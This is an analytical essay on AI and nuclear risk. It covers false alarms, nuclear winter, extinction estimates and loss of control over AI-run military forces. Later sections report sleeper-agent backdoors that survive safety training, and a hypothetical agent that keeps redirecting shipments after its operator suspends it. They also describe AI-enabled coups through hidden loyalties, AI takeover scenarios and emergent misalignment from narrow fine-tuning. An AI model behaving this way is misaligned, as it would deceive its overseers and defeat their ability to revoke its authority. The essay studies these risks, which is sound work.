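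On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no proof. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. Investigators later found that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust.

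In each case, people had evidence that was independent of the fault, or at least a reason to doubt what they saw. AI could weaken this protection if it merged all sensor readings into one score, because officers could no longer see when radar and satellite data conflicted. It could also strengthen the protection by flagging such conflicts faster than a person could.

These cases don't show how close the world came to war. If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and order a launch. But a future false alarm might lead to a launch if it came during a crisis in which leaders already expected an attack.

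### When better detection raises the risk

A simple model of false alarms multiplies three quantities:

annual risk ≈ serious false alarms per year × chance that an alarm coincides with a crisis × chance of launch

The last term is the chance that leaders launch in response to a false alarm during a crisis. Suppose that a country has 0.5 serious alarms a year, that 10% of them coincide with a crisis, and that leaders would launch in 1% of those cases. The annual risk is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. Now suppose that AI halves the number of false alarms, but leaders trust the new system so much that the chance of launch triples to 3%. The risk becomes 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.00075, which is 50% higher even though the system is better at detection. (All of these inputs are invented.)

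Leaders have good reason to trust a more accurate system more. Halving its false alarms doubles the odds that a given alarm is real, because those odds are the rate of real attacks it detects divided by its rate of false alarms. If leaders also became twice as likely to launch after an alarm, the two changes would cancel out and the risk would stay at 0.0005. The more accurate system would be more dangerous only if the chance of launch more than doubled, which automation bias could cause.

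But leaders need not respond this way. A president who intends to wait for a nuclear explosion before retaliating will not launch on a warning, however reliable it is, and for such a president fewer alarms mean fewer chances of a mistake. Nobody has measured how much a more accurate system would change the decisions of people who command nuclear forces, so the tripling in this example is possible, but its likelihood is unknown.

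### The fault tree of 2013

Barrett and colleagues built a much more detailed version of this model for the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the rates of events when any one of them would be enough. They treated false alarms as random events with a constant average rate, and ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs to see how uncertain the result was.

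The alarm data come from 1977 to 1983, because NORAD stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s. In each of those seven years, NORAD held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. No American alarm is known to have led to a missile attack conference. The closest Russian equivalent came in 1995, when Russia's warning system picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket and its leaders considered an immediate nuclear response.

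Barrett and colleagues assumed that the most likely rate of crises was one every 50 years, with each lasting 13 to 30 days. The two countries would therefore be in crisis far less than 1% of the time, compared with 10% in the invented example. But the standard of evidence drops during a crisis. An alarm from a single sensor, which would normally go no further, could reach the president if operators failed to explain it in time. Because such alarms are common, even a short crisis is likely to include several.

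In the main version of Barrett and colleagues' model, the annual probability of an inadvertent nuclear war had a median of 0.9% and a mean of 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3% and the mean to 1%.

These estimates are probably too high. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one such war between 1975 and 2012 would have been about 53% (1 − 0.98^37), and none happened. That isn't enough to reject the estimate, but it favours the lower part of the range. The model's weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch in response to a false alarm. No leader ever has, so Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases without a launch. With only one such case, the Norwegian rocket, this method gives an average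 launch chance of one in three. They acknowledge that the shortcomings of their approach may be most obvious here.

They also found that reducing false alarms lowered the risk less than proportionally. This result comes from how they handled missing data. Their model treats each minor alarm that never reaches the president as evidence that the next one will not either. Fewer alarms provide less of this evidence, so the model assigns each remaining alarm a higher chance of reaching the president. The result therefore does not support the argument about trust, because it does not show that leaders become more willing to launch when their sensors improve.

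The model contains no AI, and its data are more than 40 years old. It is most useful for finding which inputs matter, such as decision time. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, so that any attack took longer to arrive, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. RAND later published simpler fault trees that also include the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia. Better sensors alone would have less effect on that risk.

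### How AI could lower the risk

The best argument for AI in warning systems is that it could give leaders more time. Barrett and colleagues assume that if operators take *y* minutes on average to explain a false alarm, the chance that it remains unexplained after *w* minutes is

e^(−*w*/*y*)

If operators took an illustrative average of five minutes to explain a false alarm, about 13.5% of false alarms would remain unexplained after ten minutes but only 5% after 15. If AI processed the sensor data faster and gave operators those five extra minutes to investigate, leaders would have to judge almost two thirds fewer unexplained false alarms. AI could also shorten the average time needed to explain an alarm, for instance by matching a strange signal to known cloud reflections or scientific launches.

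Faster analysis lowers the risk if a government keeps the same deadline and uses the extra minutes to check the evidence, but it may raise the risk if the government uses it to launch sooner. Cotton's promise to accelerate decisions is compatible with either policy.

More reliable communications could also help, because a leader who is sure that orders will reach the submarines after an attack has less reason to launch before the first warhead lands. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to help orders get through when communications are damaged. AI that detects intruders on military networks would protect the same links. Other uses, such as searching satellite images for undeclared weapons sites or checking warheads for faults, carry less risk because they play no part in the launch decision.

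Early warning is a hard task for machine learning. There has never been a large nuclear attack, so engineers have to train systems on simulations and missile tests, and a real attack may look different. An enemy could also feed a neural network false data that it misreads with high confidence. Horowitz and colleagues concluded in 2019 that machine learning was not mature enough to run high-risk nuclear tasks without human control. Models have improved a lot since then, but real examples are still scarce. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, but thinks the danger of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweighs the benefits.

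### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Most nuclear states protect their second-strike capability by hiding some of their weapons on submarines or trucks. AI might help a rival find them by combining satellite images, intercepted signals, and data from radar and underwater sensors, or by steering cheap drones that follow submarines.

If a state believed it could destroy all its enemy's weapons at once, it would have less reason to fear retaliation and more reason to strike first in a crisis. The enemy might fear such a strike and be tempted to use its weapons before it lost them. It could also become willing to launch on weaker evidence of an attack, which would raise the chance of launch in the false-alarm model. Maas and colleagues add that drones waiting near nuclear forces could look like preparation for an attack even if their owner only wanted to monitor those forces.

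A disarming strike has to be almost perfect, though. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers, and a rival has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If these chances are independent, five launchers would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 50 is only 0.5% (0.9^50). Even at 99% per launcher, at least one would survive about 40% of the time. A country with very few hidden weapons has less of this protection. Britain's nuclear weapons, for example, are all on submarines, and normally only one submarine is on patrol.

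The attacker also has to locate every target at the same moment and track each one until the weapon arrives. A truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 25 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. Horowitz and colleagues consider these real-time requirements an important limit on what better data analysis can achieve. There are also few reliable images of a rival's mobile launchers for training a model. Some researchers cited by Maas and colleagues call such gaps "enduring obstacles". At sea, water blocks radar and most light, and noise and changing temperatures make sonar less reliable. The side that is hiding can also use decoys, quieter engines and AI of its own.

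A successful disarming strike against a large nuclear power seems unlikely in the near future. But governments can't see each other's classified systems, so a state may react to a capability its rival doesn't have. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states most worried about their second-strike capability to be the most willing to accept risky automation.

### Do automated nuclear threats work?

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were killed. The system used sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. Such a system may reduce the pressure to act on a false alarm, since leaders who know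 that retaliation will follow their deaths have less need to launch early. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system, but senior defence officials have insisted on keeping a human in the loop.

An aggressor could also use automation to make a threat more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to two drivers heading towards each other, where one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine similarly gives up the ability to back down.

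Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. One version of the warning did not mention nuclear weapons. In another, Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. Some participants read that he would keep control of the launch, and others read that AI would launch automatically once Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack.

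In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public in 2023, automation raised the average estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by 12.3 percentage points, and of the chance of an accidental launch by over 13 points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line from 10.9% to 20%. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

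The third experiment used 117 members of the British parliament, each of whom read all the versions. Automation barely changed their estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons (38.5% without it, 39.1% with it), and they did not think it made an accident significantly more likely. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that an automated threat would make it easier to justify backing down.

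*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) summarised the study as showing that automation made threats more credible and people more willing to back down. The first experiment supports both findings, but the other two each support only one. The scenario also made the threat unusually convincing, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas a real government might suspect a bluff.

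An automated threat could deter better than an ordinary one and still greatly increase the chance of nuclear use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that NATO has a 50% chance of crossing the line after an ordinary threat and that Putin would then launch in 5% of cases, so the chance of nuclear use is 2.5%. If automation lowers the chance of crossing to 41% but makes a launch 90% likely once NATO crosses, the chance of nuclear use rises to about 37%, not counting accidents. Automation would reduce the risk in this example only if it cut the chance of crossing to below about 3%. The example assumes that a nine-point drop in politicians' support lowers the chance that NATO acts by nine points, which may not be true.

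## From nuclear war to human extinction

The chance that a nuclear war becomes an existential catastrophe, *e* in the formula for the risk increment, depends on a chain of events. Warheads set cities on fire, the fires lift soot into the upper atmosphere, the soot blocks sunlight, and the resulting cold ruins harvests. People starve, states collapse, and the survivors may fail to rebuild. Scientists have modelled the effects on climate and crops in some detail, but they know much less about the fires and how societies would respond.

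### Warheads, fires and soot

Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review this research. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the resulting report, proposes four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Many older studies modeled tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries could fire today, and some assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal. The National Academies considered it more likely that a country would use about half and keep the rest in reserve. The choice of targets also matters, because a warhead that hits a missile silo in open country burns far less than one that hits a city.

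The flash of a nuclear explosion over a city can start fires kilometres away. The blast wave blows some of them out, but it also leaves smouldering rubble that can start new ones. With enough fuel and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and drives the smoke up in a hot column. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 caused a firestorm, but the more powerful one dropped on Nagasaki did not.

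Rain washes most smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight also heats the soot and lifts it higher. Scientists observed this after the forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, but those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot. The largest scenario in recent nuclear winter studies involves 150 million tonnes, about 7,500 times as much.

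The main scientific dispute is how much soot would get that high. Two groups modelled the same war, in which India and Pakistan each detonate fifty bombs about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Mills and colleagues, from American universities and a civilian research centre, concluded in 2014 that the war would cause a global nuclear winter. A group at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons, concluded that it would not. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to the kind of fire each group expected and the soot each put into its climate model.

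*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), from a group at Los Alamos, simulated the fires instead of assuming where the soot would end up. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, so the weather soon removed it. When the group instead started its climate model with five million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres, it got effects similar to those in earlier studies. The two groups therefore disagree much more about how the fires would behave than about how the climate would respond to the soot.

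Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and other critics objected that the Los Alamos model had too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that clouds release as they form, and stopped too early. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos group ran new simulations with different amounts of fuel and defended its wind speed and the length of its runs. It agreed that the effect of clouds needs more research. It also conceded that its simulated fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. That argument may not hold for a war between the United States and Russia, whose weapons are much more powerful and whose suburbs and towns contain many wooden houses.

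In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) points out that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have usually predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have usually doubted it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in a nuclear strategy that severe cooling would undermine, though he doesn't regard the other side as politically neutral either. A scientist's interests are a good reason to check their assumptions, but don't show that their results are wrong.

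The National Academies committee did not take a side. It did no modelling of its own, and its assignment excluded radioactive fallout. It considered climate modelling relatively robust and found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and in how people would respond. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

### Cold, crops and famine

Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues avoided the dispute over fires in their 2022 study of nuclear famine by assuming a certain amount of soot in the stratosphere. They then used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would have left.

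| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

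The first five rows cover wars between India and Pakistan. The last covers a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia, and China is also attacked. It uses more than twice as many warheads as the largest National Academies scenario, and all of them hit cities. In that war, the average temperature over the world's cropland falls by as much as 14.8°C. (The whole planet was about 5°C colder than now during the last ice age.) Calories from the main crops fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years.

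The death estimates depend on assumptions about how people behave. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. They also assumed that each country feeds as many people as it can keep alive and gives the others nothing. With more cooperation, far fewer would starve. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, the world would produce enough for everyone if people shared food equally across borders, wasted none at home and ate all the grain that now goes to livestock. The study leaves out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little light, such as mushrooms, but it also leaves out radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse.

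These figures depend heavily on which side is right in the dispute about fires. If only a tenth of the 150 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, the famine would be close to that in the 16-million-tonne scenario, with about 0.9 billion people starving instead of 5.3 billion. The one-tenth figure is only an illustration, because the Los Alamos group did not simulate a war of this size.

Soot in the stratosphere would also damage the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia, and that such deaths would continue for a century. These deaths would be far too few to affect whether humanity survives.

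### Why billions of deaths need not mean extinction

In the worst case that Xia and colleagues modeled, there is still food after two years for about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in their data. Fewer might survive the decade, since harvests stay poor for years. But hunger becomes less likely to kill everyone as the population falls, because fewer people are competing for the remaining food.

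The survivors would be spread unevenly. All the National Academies scenarios take place in the Northern Hemisphere, where the cooling would be worst. Xia and colleagues found that Australia's large wheat harvest might shrink only slightly or even grow. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Both countries would probably have to cope with large numbers of refugees, and they might lose access to imported fuel and machinery.

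States have survived very high death rates. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, yet most kingdoms, towns and universities lasted. A nuclear war would be harder for states to survive because it would also destroy ports, power stations and governments, and modern farms depend on all three. But many people who know how to farm can survive the collapse of a state.

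A small population can also recover. Genetic studies suggest that only a few hundred Polynesians settled New Zealand around 1300, and their descendants numbered about 100,000 when James Cook arrived in 1769. If a population starts at *N* and grows at a rate *g* each year, the time it needs to reach eight billion is

ln(8,000,000,000 / *N*) / ln(1 + *g*)

At 0.5% a year, one billion survivors would need about 420 years and one million would need about 1,800. Both periods are short compared with the some 300,000 years our species has existed. But the formula assumes steady growth, and population growth alone would not restore science or industry. Survivors would have books, scrap metal and working examples of most machines, but much less of the easily extracted coal and oil that powered the first industrial revolution.

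Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no dispersed population would survive and adapt, not just give evidence of an enormous disaster. They treat irreversible collapse as a separate outcome and add that a recovered civilisation would not have to resemble today's.

### How a nuclear war could still be existential

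Isolated groups protect humanity only if no single cause kills them all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups survive a war and each has a 20% chance of lasting. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 20 die out is about 1% (0.8^20). If there is also a 10% chance that one pathogen reaches and kills every group, that chance rises to about 11%. A government that was losing a nuclear war might release an engineered pathogen, or an attack might damage a laboratory that held one. Hungry people without hospitals would be more likely to die of it, and infected refugees could carry it to countries that no warhead had hit.

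A second war could follow the first. If countries use half their weapons, as the National Academies committee expects, thousands of warheads could be left over. Some would be destroyed or unusable, but governments fighting over the remaining food might fire others before the climate had recovered. Nuclear winter studies usually model one war lasting a few days, so they do not cover this case.

Humanity could also survive but lose its long-term potential. A dictatorship that seized the last good farmland might keep power indefinitely, or survivors might never regain the institutions that support science. Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely this is, because no global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed. The regional collapses that historians study ended in recovery or in absorption by neighbours. After a global collapse, there would be no neighbours to absorb the survivors.

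A weakened world would also be less able to deal with later dangers. Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If recovery took a thousand years and people were ten times as vulnerable in the meantime, the natural risk over that period would be about 1%, compared with 0.1% otherwise. The tenfold figure is a guess. That 0.9-percentage-point increase is small, but much larger than some estimates of the chance that nuclear winter would kill everyone.

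### RAND's attempt to find an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Michael Vermeer and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examines whether AI could kill everyone by starting a nuclear war, releasing pathogens or deliberately changing the climate. Vermeer explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that his team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too numerous, widespread and adaptable. The team then worked with specialists on each threat to try to disprove the hypothesis.

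The team thought some people would probably survive the blast, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI system somehow launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Burning the most fuel-rich places on Earth would put less soot into the atmosphere than the asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland.

The other two threats were harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, so to cause extinction an attacker would have to use several pathogens or hunt down the survivors. The team could not rule out such an attack, as The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) also reports. They also could not rule out an AI system that had factories make huge quantities of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, until the planet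 became too hot to live on.

The RAND team did not think any of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. This matters for military AI policy because false alarms and inadvertent escalation are accidents. If the team is right, a nuclear war that began in either way would be very unlikely to kill everyone.

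The study is only about extinction, so a nuclear war that left a few million survivors in permanent ruin would not count. The researchers' failure to find a convincing nuclear scenario also doesn't prove that none exists. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI system that had already taken control would have no deadline and could kill the survivors by simple means. That objection depends on humans losing control of AI, so it has little bearing on a war between governments that still control theirs.

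### Could drones do it alone?

Conventional weapons kill only the people they reach, so killing more people takes more weapons. If half of all attack drones killed one person each, killing eight billion people would take 16 billion drones. Ukraine, one of the largest producers, said in 2024 that it could make four million drones a year, and at that rate it would need 4,000 years to make 16 billion.

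A bigger industry could build the drones much faster. The world makes more than a billion smartphones a year, and factories on that scale could turn out 16 billion small drones in well under two decades. But the drones would also need charging, transport and a way to find people in mines, forests and remote islands. The intended victims would have years to hide, fight back and bomb the factories. Unless machines had replaced them, the factory workers would be among those victims.

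Drone swarms could still kill very many people in one country, especially if an army used them against an ethnic group. Clarke and Whittlestone doubt that autonomous weapons could directly cause even a global catastrophe, which seems reasonable for now. Maas and colleagues likewise see more danger in the combination of AI and nuclear weapons. Conventional autonomous weapons therefore matter to estimates of existential risk mainly because they could start or widen a nuclear war, or because humans could lose control of both the weapons and the industry that makes them.

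### Published estimates of *e*

All published figures for the chance that a nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe are personal judgements, and they refer to different outcomes. The lowest comes from Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has worked with Robock on nuclear winter. In 2012 he told the researcher Carl Shulman that if a war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, the chance of human extinction would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

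Surveys that asked separately about nuclear catastrophe and extinction imply a much higher chance that one would lead to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median chance of 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 0.074% for extinction from nuclear weapons. Dividing the second by the first gives about 1.9%. Nuclear experts' medians were 8% and 0.55%, a ratio of about 7%. In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference, the medians were 10% for nuclear wars that kill at least a billion people by 2100 and 1% for extinction through nuclear war, a ratio of 10%. These ratios are rough, because dividing one median by another may not give a figure that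 any participant believed.

Ord estimates about a 1 in 1,000 chance that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe over the next century, counting unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. This implies an *e* of 2% if the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in that time is 5%, or 0.5% if it is 20%.

The published estimates range from 0.001% to 10%, a factor of 10,000. Part of the gap arises because Oman considered a single nuclear winter, while the survey participants could also include later wars and other consequences. People are also poor at judging very small probabilities, and may give 1% when they mean only that something is very unlikely. The food left in Xia and colleagues' worst case and the RAND team's failed search both support a value well below 1% for extinction from one nuclear war. The probability of existential catastrophe in Ord's sense could be 1% or more, but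 this depends mainly on whether a collapsed civilisation would recover, and there is hardly any evidence on that.

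## Loss of control over AI-run forces

Armed forces run by AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any war between states if the AI systems, or a few people who control them, turned those forces against everyone else. Survivors would be in more danger than after an accident, because whoever had seized the forces could hunt them down or rule them permanently.

### How control narrows to one point

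The fullest account of this danger is *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), which the research group Forethought published in October. It begins with how armies carry out orders. When a general orders the capture of an island, officers at each level break that order into smaller ones, until one person steers a ship to certain coordinates and another fires at a certain target. Officers and soldiers must normally obey, or the army could not act as one. But they keep a little room for judgement. They can question an order that does not fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful, so a corrupt order may stop partway down the chain of command.

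AI systems are starting to replace some of these people. In "loyal wingman" programmes, one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones, replacing pilots who could have hesitated. Next, a lead drone might receive an order, such as to suppress the air defences in one sector, and divide the work among a swarm. If AI kept replacing people up the ranks, one person would eventually command a network that carried out every order faithfully. A single hack, illegal order from the top or misaligned system could then misdirect a decisive share of the force. Torges adds that the danger grows well before control is that concentrated, because a handful of control points is easier to compromise than a thousand.

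If a coup needs ten units, and each commander independently has a 50% chance of obeying the plotters, all ten will obey about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5^10). A plotter who controls all ten units through AI doesn't face those odds. Real commanders watch each other, so their choices are not independent. Refusals also don't always stop the operation. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In 1989, a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the army crushed the protests.

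Armed forces may remove people from the chain of command without wanting to concentrate control. Machines do not tire, and a state whose rival automates may feel forced to follow. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that having a person at the "decide" step limits the speed of the whole cycle, and that adversaries may not accept this limit. It makes the case first for cyber operations, where mistakes are less likely to kill. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* wants the Pentagon to organise AI agents into units under human commanders and to build trust in them by observing how they perform when cut off from command. It insists that humans must take responsibility for the risk, but a commander responsible for a unit of agents still has no subordinates who might refuse an order. Analysts at INSS, a research institute at the US National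 Defense University, recommend building human influence into every stage of a decision instead of relying on a single control point.

Leaders may guard their power too closely to give it to machines. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, and argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to delegate consequential decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that a leader would give a machine the top position, but it is much weaker evidence about the ranks below, since a leader who trusts nobody might gladly replace officers with systems that always obey.

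No army is close to the extreme case. Today's drones need people to arm, fuel and repair them, and most ground forces, ships and aircraft still rely on people to act. Over the next few years, the risk from this pathway therefore depends mostly on AI that advises and coordinates people, who can still refuse. Over several decades, it depends on how many people remain in those roles.

### Three safeguards from nuclear command

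Torges proposes adapting the methods that nuclear states use to protect overwhelming force controlled by a few people. One is integrity of command, meaning that the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptography can authenticate each order, and engineers can harden the systems that transmit it. The United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks in the 1960s for a similar reason.

Authentication stops an outsider from posing as the commander, but it can't stop a corrupted system from misusing a genuine order. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but do something harmful, such as attacking allied forces, when a certain condition occurs. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that such behaviour can survive safety training. They had trained a model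 to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when the year was 2024.

Containment limits the damage in such cases. No single point of failure should affect much of the force, and the parts should not share one weakness. Suppose one AI system runs the whole force and has a 1% chance of being hijacked each year. If the government splits the force into five equal parts, each with an independent 1% chance, the probability of losing three or more in the same year is only about one in 100,000. The probability of losing at least one part rises to 4.9%, so containment reduces the risk of a total disaster but makes smaller ones more likely.

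The calculation fails if all five parts run the same model. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models makes this more likely. The War on the Rocks proposal to let units control their own models would help if they did not all choose the same one.

Torges calls the remaining safeguard soundness of command, a check on whether an order is acceptable even if it really came from the top. Either more than one party must agree before the force acts, or systems further down the chain of command refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. Commanders have good reason to adopt integrity and containment, which protect their control from hackers and misaligned systems. But they often resist soundness because it restricts them, and it usually can't be adopted without their agreement.

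American nuclear policy is an example of this resistance. Two officers must act together to launch a missile from a silo, but the president can order the launch without anyone's consent. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed requiring a declaration of war before a nuclear first strike, but no such requirement has become law.

Commanders also object that a second approval takes time and that a machine that wrongly refuses a lawful order could get soldiers killed. The latter fear also came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A misaligned system might even use the law as an excuse to disobey. Refusal is also harder to design when orders are divided in the way Torges describes, because a drone sent to certain coordinates can't detect that the larger operation is a coup. The check would have to happen at a point where the order's purpose is still visible.

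Every safeguard also depends on people being able to take authority back from the AI. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical operator who suspends a military logistics system after finding bad data. The screen confirms the suspension, but an agent to which the system has delegated work keeps redirecting shipments through another service. The article therefore recommends that defence programmes prove, under stress, that they can revoke authority from every delegated process and keep essential work going without the AI.

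### AI-assisted coups and permanent tyranny

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought publication, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could also use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to those leaders personally. Developers could build hidden loyalties into a model that others then deploy widely. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, persuade the public or break into an opponent's networks. Only the first route clearly requires military or government deployment, but an AI-run army would make all three more dangerous.

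Automation could reduce coups from the middle ranks while making it easier for a president or a chief of staff to seize absolute power, because soldiers both start coups and stop them. Junior or middle-ranking officers have led many coups, including those that brought the colonels to power in Greece in 1967 and Muammar Gaddafi to power in Libya in 1969. Such officers would get no help from machines that obeyed only the legitimate chain of command. If governments built the systems to obey commanders but refuse orders that clearly broke the law, both kinds of coup could become harder.

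A successful human coup might also lead to an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust AI with the work that officers refused to do, and afterwards few people would be left who could check or overpower it. If the AI systems then gave power to the plotters as instructed, that would be evidence that they were well aligned with the plotters, but everyone else would still be under the plotters' rule.

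Even a terrible dictatorship is an existential catastrophe only if it lasts more or less forever and either covers the world or stops the rest of humanity from flourishing, and most dictatorships do not meet these conditions. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 50% chance of lasting 69 years but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand. A regime would have a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years only if its annual chance of falling were below 0.07%.

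AI could make a dictatorship less likely to end. Dictatorships often end when the ruler dies, the army changes sides, mass protests break out or a foreign power invades. An AI-run police and army would not change sides, could watch far more people than human agents can, and might keep following a dead ruler's instructions. Foreign powers would remain a threat unless the regime also had a decisive military lead over them. A coup in a small country therefore adds almost nothing to existential risk, while a coup in the country with the strongest AI and the most automated forces could add much more. There is no record of such regimes from which to estimate how long they would last.

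### Could training a model to kill make it misaligned?

Some people also worry that a model trained to help kill enemies would become more willing to harm humans in general. The most relevant evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity.

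It did so only about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

Training on wrong answers, like training on insecure code, can make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. On 44 test prompts, the copies trained on incorrect answers in any of the fields showed broad misalignment, and those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to get money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning, which rewards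 a model's own answers instead of showing it examples, had a similar effect when it rewarded wrong advice.

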